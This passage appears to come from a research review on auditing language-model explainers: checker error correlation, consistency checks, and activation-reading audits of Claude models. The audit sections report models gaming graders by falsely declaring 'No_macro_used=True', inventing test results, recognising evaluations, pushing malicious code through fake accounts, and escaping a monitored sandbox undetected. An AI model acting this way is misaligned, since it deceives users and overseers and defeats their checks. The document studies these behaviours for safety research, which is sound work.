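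|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs, matched to mass-mean probes | 9.3 | 4.0 | 13.3 |
| Mass-mean probes | 5.4 | 3.7 | 9.1 |
| Outputs, matched to logistic probes | 10.5 | 4.0 | 14.5 |
| Logistic probes | 4.6 | 4.2 | 8.8 |

Almost all of the improvement is in the first column, so the probes shared fewer errors because they made fewer errors. They were no more independent of each other than the outputs were, with an average correlation of 0.28 for the mass-mean probes and 0.25 for the matched outputs.

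The comparison favours the probes because only they were trained on labelled claims. Both probes in a pair were also trained on the same claims, which could make their errors more alike. When Gorbett and colleagues trained them on separate halves of the data, the correlation fell by 0.04 for logistic probes and stayed about the same for mass-mean probes, and false agreement didn't change. The probes cut false agreement from 21.0% to 10.2% on the misconception questions but made no difference on short factual statements.

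An auditor who uses probes instead of answers can therefore expect fewer shared errors. But a second probe exposed only about 40% of the better probe's errors on average, so the auditor shouldn't treat agreement between two probes as independent confirmation.

### Choosing a checker from another family

Using a checker from a different developer, as auditors are often advised to do, lowered error correlation in experiments by Gorbett and colleagues but did not consistently reduce false agreement. With mass-mean probes, the average error correlation fell from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With logistic probes, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, while false agreement rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

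The formula explains why the gain is so small. Suppose two checkers each accept 20% of false claims. Reducing ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers the share of false claims that both accept from 9.8% to 8.2%. Halving one checker's error rate instead, with ρ still at 0.36, lowers that share to 6.3%.

Part of the pattern came from the choice of models. Two of the five families had only one model each, so these models appeared only in mixed pairs, and their below-average accuracy raised the false agreement rate of those pairs. Without them, mixed pairs had the same rate as same-family pairs with logistic probes, and a rate about one percentage point lower with mass-mean probes. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the choice of pair matters far more than whether its models share a family. The least correlated pair can also have more false agreement than other pairs. On questions about passages,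 its rate was 12.8%, compared with 6.3% for the best pair, because its models were less accurate.

Studies of written answers also found small family effects. Chen measured average correlations of 0.53 within families and 0.46 across them on a mixed set of tests, and 0.40 and 0.38 on a harder one. Kohli found a difference of 0.05, and the three most correlated pairs each combined models from different families, with Claude and Gemini the most correlated. However, that panel had only two same-family pairs. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found no clear family effect when 15 models made rough numerical estimates.

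Whether two models come from the same family matters more when one checks the other's work. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) had models solve problems in logic, mathematics and general knowledge, then mark their own and one another's solutions. They measured the gain from checking, which is how much more often accepted solutions were right than solutions in general. If a model solves 60% of problems and 75% of its accepted solutions are right, the gain is 15 points. The gain was largest when the checker came from another family and smallest when models checked themselves. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept wrong solutions from themselves or others in their family, and slightly less likely to accept wrong solutions from other families.

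Self-checking may add little partly because some models already check their work as they answer, so the remaining errors are ones they have already missed once. Qwen3 models did this in 96% of their answers. *Verification Mirage* (2026) found a similar bias on questions about medical images, where every checker was more likely to accept a wrong answer if it had produced it. The checkers weren't told which model had written each answer, and the analysis adjusted for how lenient each checker was and how convincing each model's errors were.

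The difference probably comes from the source of the claims. Gorbett and colleagues used fixed claims from data sets, whereas a false claim written by a model is usually one that the model rates as plausible, and models from the same family may rate it as plausible too. They expect that errors may be more correlated on model-written claims, but did not test this. Since a verbalizer writes its own claims, a text checker from another model family probably helps the auditor more than the results on fixed claims suggest. Replacing the verbalizer is harder, because the auditor would also have to train the new one to read the target's activations.

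The auditor could also compare how candidate checkers write, which requires no answer key. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and compressed them in pairs, much as a zip program would. Two answers share structure if they take up much less space compressed together than separately. Pairs with less shared structure, after correction for length and character frequency, chose the same wrong answer less often on ten unrelated tests. The effect is modest. The average partial correlation was −0.22, with similarity of meaning and ability held constant, and in majority votes, groups of five models chosen for having less shared structure gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups.

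### Finding shared errors through contradictions

An auditor usually doesn't know which claims are false, and so can't calculate false agreement directly. Gorbett and colleagues propose a minimum estimate, the *consistency floor*, that needs no answer key. They pair each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". Exactly one of the two is true, so a checker that accepts both must be wrong about one. If two checkers each accept both statements, they have accepted the same false claim, even if the auditor doesn't know which one.

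In the paper's example, two checkers judge 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false statement. Both checkers accept the false statement in 10 pairs, and in 6 of those both also accept the true one. False agreement is 10% and the consistency floor is 6%. In the other 4 of those 10 pairs, both checkers accept the false statement and reject the true one, which the paper calls a flip. These answers are consistent, so the auditor can't distinguish them from correct ones. If we swapped which statement in each pair was true, the checkers' answers would look the same, but every shared flip would become a shared correct answer. No amount of unlabelled data can therefore show how many shared flips there are, unless the auditor assumes something more about the errors.

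The table shows how much of the false agreement the floor detected on the four data sets that have suitable pairs.

| Reader | Short facts | Questions on passages | Pairs of texts | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs, normal threshold | 98% | 74% | 71% | 85% |
| Outputs, matched to mass-mean probes | 78% | 33% | 30% | 45% |
| Mass-mean probes | 77% | 5% | 21% | 34% |

The floor works best for checkers that answer yes to almost everything, because they often contradict themselves. It works badly for checkers that have learned to be consistent, including these probes, which were trained on both statements of each pair. On questions about passages, 73% of the probes' false agreement consisted of shared flips. Two consistent checkers can therefore still share many errors when the floor is near zero.

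The floor can still reveal a serious problem before anyone has labelled the data. On the three data sets other than short facts, typically 8% to 37% of the statements that two models' matched outputs both accepted were false, and the floor alone showed that at least 2% to 11% were false.

### Ranking the claims that both checkers accept

The floor doesn't show which of the claims that both checkers consistently accept are false. Gorbett and colleagues therefore trained a detector on both models' activations to rank jointly accepted claims by how likely they are to be false. The table gives the detector's average AUC with mass-mean probes, first on the kind of data it was trained on and then on a data set left out of training. The last column is for ordinary logistic truth probes, which were trained to separate true claims from false ones without labels about agreement.

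| Data set | Detector, familiar data | Detector, new data | Truth probes, familiar data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short facts | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.98 |
| Film reviews | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Questions on passages | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| Misconceptions | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.93 |

On new data, the detector did well only on film reviews. On misconceptions, it was barely better than guessing. On short facts, its AUC fell as low as 0.11 for some pairs of models, meaning it usually ranked true claims as more suspicious than false ones. The two columns for the detector cover slightly different sets of model pairs, but that doesn't explain drops this large.

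A detector that used only the better model's activations did at least as well as one that combined both models' activations, and the truth probes did better still. Shared errors apparently leave no trace that appears only in the combined activations. An auditor gains more from a better probe than from a detector designed for agreement.

A simpler score uses the *margin*, the distance between the less certain probe's output and its threshold. It needs no labels beyond those used to train the probes. Its average AUC was 0.77 with logistic probes and 0.71 with mass-mean probes, compared with 0.66 and 0.64 for detectors transferred from other data. If an auditor reviewed the 10% of jointly accepted claims with the smallest margins, about 23% of those claims would be false, compared with 10% of a random sample.

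### From verdicts to descriptions

To apply these results to explainers, the auditor has to connect verdicts with descriptions. A description consists of claims, and a verbalizer that writes a false claim has in effect accepted it. A checker then accepts or rejects the same claim, so the formula for false agreement applies whatever the claim is about. The studies found positively correlated errors in almost every setting. The likely causes, such as similar training text, also affect verbalizers, and a verbalizer and a checker with the same base model have even more in common. The auditor should therefore expect the verbalizer's errors to be correlated with the checker's.

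Even a moderate correlation between the verbalizer's and checker's errors makes the check much weaker. Suppose the verbalizer accepts 10% of false claims, the checker accepts 5%, and the correlation (ρ) is 0.3. The checker then accepts about 25% of the false claims that the verbalizer accepts. An auditor who had tested the checker only on unrelated claims would expect 5%.

The value of ρ is the weak point, because the studies measured it on claims about numbers, texts and events, and it may be quite different for claims about what a model represents. Two verbalizers could misread an activation in unrelated ways, which would make their errors less correlated. They could also both fail to read it and fall back on the same guess, which would make their errors more correlated than any in these studies. One verbalizer fell back on guessing when it inferred fictional people's tastes from their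 names.

The argument is also about two checkers, and the target model does not check its own explanation. If the bank's model links a surname to irregular work, the claim "this applicant has an irregular employment history" can be false while "the model treats this applicant as having one" is true. A text checker that compares the description with the applicant's file tests only the first claim, but an auditor who wants to know why the model refused her needs the second.

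The consistency floor has a similar problem. An auditor could ask two activation oracles whether the model represents the applicant's work as steady, and then whether it represents the work as irregular. Both oracles could be right to answer yes to both questions, even though this looks like a shared error, because a model can represent both ideas at once. For example, the covering letter might describe a steady job while the surname suggests the opposite.

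Researchers could measure ρ for explainers directly by using model organisms, which are models with a known hidden property. They could train several verbalizers for the same model organism, using different starting weights or training data, and ask each verbalizer about the same true and false claims. Because the researchers already know which claims are true, they could calculate each verbalizer's error rate and count how often two of them accept the same false claim.

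## What audits of production models have shown

Production models, the ones companies offer to customers, have no planted secrets that researchers could use to score an explainer, so auditors need other evidence that a description is right. Anthropic used NLAs to audit its model Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report what the descriptions suggested and how they checked those descriptions.

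### A fault traced to its training data

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case, the model replied in Russian to a message that mentioned vodka. The Russian reply did not depend on the word "vodka", since the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed it to "champagne". The NLA's descriptions also mentioned Russian at words that came before "vodka".

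The researchers then counted the languages named in the descriptions of five conversations in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. The language of the reply appeared in the descriptions long before the reply began, while other foreign languages almost never appeared. A verbalizer that named foreign languages at random would not produce this pattern.

The descriptions suggested that the model took slight cues as signs of a user's "real" native language. The researchers therefore suspected that the training data contained prompts that someone had translated into English without translating the responses. They searched the data and found such examples. This is the audit's best-supported finding because the confirming evidence came from outside both models, so a mistaken association shared by the verbalizer and the target could not have produced it. Retraining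 the model without those examples would directly test whether they caused the language switching.

In another case, the model had to use a calculator tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 when the right answer was 491. It reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. Some NLA descriptions referred to deception, but only at the reported answer and not before it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore concluded that the model had merely registered the mismatch, though an auditor could have taken the descriptions as evidence that it had planned to mislead the user. They checked their conclusion with an *attribution graph*, which estimates how much each internal feature contributed to an output. The model had worked out an answer ending in 91 before it called the tool, and that answer influenced the reply more than the tool's result did.

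### Unspoken reasoning about grading

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the testing document released with the model, describes a more troubling case from training. The model had to complete a task without macros, which are stored sequences of commands, but it used one anyway and put the line "No_macro_used=True" at the top of its script. According to akulakov's *claude mythos preview hides its reasoning*, nothing else in the script referred to this variable. The NLA described the variable as a "trick to obscure intent from code-checking heuristics", and other descriptions mentioned a grader, although the model had written nothing about one.

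Anyone who read the script could see that the line was false. The NLA added a motive, but a verbalizer could have recovered the script from the activations and guessed the motive.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested a simpler case of the same kind by intervention. They asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, while its instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the NLA's descriptions did. The researchers replaced "reward" with "penalty" in a description, had the reconstructor (AR) turn both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation h:

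h′ = h + α · [ AR(edited text) − AR(original text) ]

Here α sets the strength of the change. The researchers averaged the difference over five descriptions and applied it at a single token, the end of the reward formula. The model then gave odd numbers more often than after a random change.

This is better evidence than the macro case because the edit changed what the model did. The edit also did more than make a word from the edited text more likely. That effect alone could explain an earlier experiment, in which changing "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description changed the rhyme of a couplet about half the time. But the behaviour in this case depended on the size of the reward, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface, so an outside auditor could not have repeated the test that way.

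### Signs that the model recognised a test

Developers want to know whether a model behaves well in a safety test only because it recognises the test. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model learns that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair, so it could blackmail him. In one run, Opus 4.6 did not blackmail him and wrote nothing about a test, but an NLA description read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

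To measure how common this is, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and had the NLA describe the activation at each one. Another language model judged whether each description referred to a test. They counted a transcript as aware if at least one of its 50 descriptions did. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand, and the judge agreed with them 97% of the time.

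By this measure, the model showed awareness of being tested in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. Anthropic reports 16% for a test of destructive actions while coding and 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of programming problems. On seven of the ten evaluations, the model never mentioned a test in its text. It mentioned one in more than 5% of transcripts only on the blackmail test.

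The researchers chose 5% because the NLA flagged 2 of 50 ordinary programming sessions (4%), both of them conversations about designing evaluations. With only 50 sessions, a 95% confidence interval for the background rate runs from about 0.5% to 14%. The result for SWE-bench Verified is well above that range, but an evaluation with a rate just over 5% might not differ from ordinary use.

The percentages also depend on how many tokens the researchers read. If each description has an independent chance q of a positive, the chance that a transcript counts as aware is

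1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

for n tokens. With q at 1%, this is about 10% for 10 tokens and 39% for 50. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call their rule arbitrary and recommend the measure only for comparisons. A figure of 20% does not mean that the model believed it was in a test 20% of the time.

### Three checks on the measurement

Nobody can observe what Opus 4.6 believed, so the researchers changed things that should strengthen or weaken the belief and checked whether the descriptions changed to match.

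They began by *steering*, which means adding a vector to the model's activations as it runs. The vector was the difference between the activations for a prompt stating that the model was being tested and those for a similar prompt without that statement. On all six evaluations they tried, adding the vector raised the NLA's measure and subtracting it lowered the measure, even where the model's text never mentioned a test.

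Part of the increase is expected, because the researchers added the vector at every layer, including the one the NLA reads. An NLA that can recognise the vector would report a test whether or not the model had itself concluded that it was being tested. The decrease is more informative, because it suggests that whatever prompted the original descriptions lay at least partly along the direction the researchers removed.

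In the next check, Claude rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to make them look more realistic. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from a chemist who wanted help identifying a compound made in the lab. The measure fell or stayed the same on all eleven, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

Anthropic also compared the evaluations with real use, and reports signs of test awareness in under 1% of conversations from claude.ai, its public chat service, among users who allowed training on their data.

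The last two checks share a weakness, because they change the text as well as the model's likely belief. The verbalizer can probably recognize the same benchmarks as Opus 4.6, so it could name SWE-bench from a few details of a programming problem even if the target had not recognized it. The judge counted "Consistent with swebench task format" as awareness. A text-only control like the one Li and colleagues used would help.

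Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider a similar alternative, asking the target afterwards whether the conversation was a test. They prefer the NLA because the question could lead the model to work out something it had not noticed at the time, and because the model might lie. These are good reasons not to replace the NLA with a question, but as a control, the answers would show how much of the NLA's result one could get from the text alone.

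### Why the NLA undercounted on the blackmail test

On the blackmail test, the NLA revealed the model's awareness of being tested in fewer transcripts than the model's own text did. The responses ran to thousands of tokens, and the model mentioned the test in only a small part of each. If that part makes up 1% of a response, a random sample of 50 tokens has a 39% chance of including any of it. Raising the chance to 95% would take about 300 tokens.

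Reading more tokens would not have solved the whole problem. Even when the researchers read tokens right next to the model's written suspicion, the descriptions did not mention it, and the researchers don't know why.

These misses were detectable only because the model had written down its suspicion. If a model doesn't write down its suspicion and the NLA also misses it, the transcript looks the same as one from a model with no suspicion. Low measured awareness on the other tests is therefore weak evidence that the model believed they were real.

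### The cost of reading every token

The researchers read only 50 tokens because an NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation it describes, so a full reading of a 10,000-token transcript would produce 5 million tokens. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists a customer price of $40 per million output tokens. At that price, the full reading would cost $200 and a sample of 50 tokens would cost $1. The developer's own costs are presumably lower, but the ratio is the same. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider full readings impractical beyond about 10,000 tokens, and production audits often involve longer transcripts.

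Training an NLA also takes a lot of compute. For Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters, the reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors, or 576 processor-hours, and raised the fraction of variance explained from 0.38 to 0.71. A frontier model would need far more. Probes and sparse autoencoders take much less compute to run and might scale to a whole training run. A developer could therefore use them to choose which passages an NLA should describe, but the NLA would then cover only the passages those tools had selected.

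### Later Claude models

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 also uses readings of the model's activations, which indicated that the model represented some of its reckless actions as transgressive while it carried them out.

Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, described a more automated audit. A Claude model read transcripts with the help of an NLA and looked for places where the target's activations suggested something it had not written. Claude also grouped the findings, and people then reviewed the groups.

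In one transcript, the target rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and reported that its second version "wins decisively" in test runs, though it had no way to run code. The NLA described the passage as "inventing a narrative of having run the experiment", which suggests that the target knew it was making up the result rather than misremembering. In another transcript, a simulated user had grown dependent on the model over many months, and the model kept directing the user to friends and a therapist. The model's behavior was exemplary, but the NLA repeatedly described the conversation as a graded exercise. Other groups included cases where the model left out a caveat that it represented as important, and cases where it represented the user as having given approval when they had not. Anthropic concluded that none of this indicated significant misalignment.

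The audit used transcripts that Anthropic's monitoring had already flagged because the target's behaviour was concerning, so it probably left out any in which a model behaved impeccably while pursuing a hidden aim. All the activations came from an early snapshot, not the model that customers received.

Claude was also involved in almost every step, as the target, the starting point for the NLA and the investigator. The same system card gives a small sign of why this matters, reporting that Mythos 5.1 graded transcripts of unacceptable behaviour about 0.1 points out of 10 more leniently when the prompt attributed them to Claude. A blind spot shared by all these copies of Claude could have a larger effect, and human reviewers who see only the resulting groups would not notice what was missing. Outsiders can't easily repeat the work, because they don't have Claude's activations.

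Anthropic reported how often test awareness seemed to affect the behaviour of Mythos 5.2, released in November. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the method. A judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more meant that the readings connected the awareness to a specific choice.

| Model | Transcripts scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|
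| Mythos 5.2 | 43% |
| Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Opus 5 | 32% |

Transcripts in which the model recognised a test but didn't act on it score lower, so the table doesn't show how common recognition was. As cheema points out, the table also doesn't show whether awareness improved or worsened the model's behaviour, or by how much. To find out, researchers could use steering to suppress the awareness and compare the model's choices with and without steering.

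In July 2026, during a test of hacking ability by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, Anthropic's Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better in later tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was due to better training or to the models detecting the test.

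The incident also shows why an auditor should be careful with a description such as "constructed scenario". Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. A thought about simulation can therefore be an excuse rather than a settled belief, and an accurate description of the activation might not show which it is.

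### Whether a production model has evaded an explainer

No production model is known to have hidden something from an activation reader, but these audits could not easily have detected it, because if a model had succeeded, the reader would have produced only harmless descriptions.

So far, the evidence of evasion comes from monitors that read text or actions. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's tests, describes an experiment in which researchers told models to break out of a simulated restricted environment. The monitor saw their actions but not their reasoning. In the least protected environment, Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards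 switched off.

The same report says that, without writing any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about six minutes. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they expected. If models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, auditors will depend more on activations, and errors in reading them will matter more.

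### Explainers validated on test prompts

According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. This figure is not comparable with Anthropic's 43%, which uses the stricter condition that the thought affected a choice.

When a model thinks it is being tested in 96% of test transcripts, it is hard to check an explainer on test prompts alone. An explainer that always reported test awareness, without reading the activations, would be right just as often. A set of 100 transcripts would contain only about four in which the model did not think it was being tested, too few to measure false alarms.

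A model's suspicion that it is being tested could also mislead explainers for other properties. Suppose researchers train a probe for deception on staged scenarios in which the model lies and ordinary conversations in which it doesn't. If the model suspects a test in nearly all the staged scenarios, the probe can separate the two sets by detecting suspicion instead of lying. It would then score well in validation but miss a lie told to a real customer when the model doesn't suspect a test. To guard against this, researchers can add staged scenarios in which the model is honest, so that suspicion no longer predicts lying. They also need examples from real use, where lies are rare and seldom labeled.
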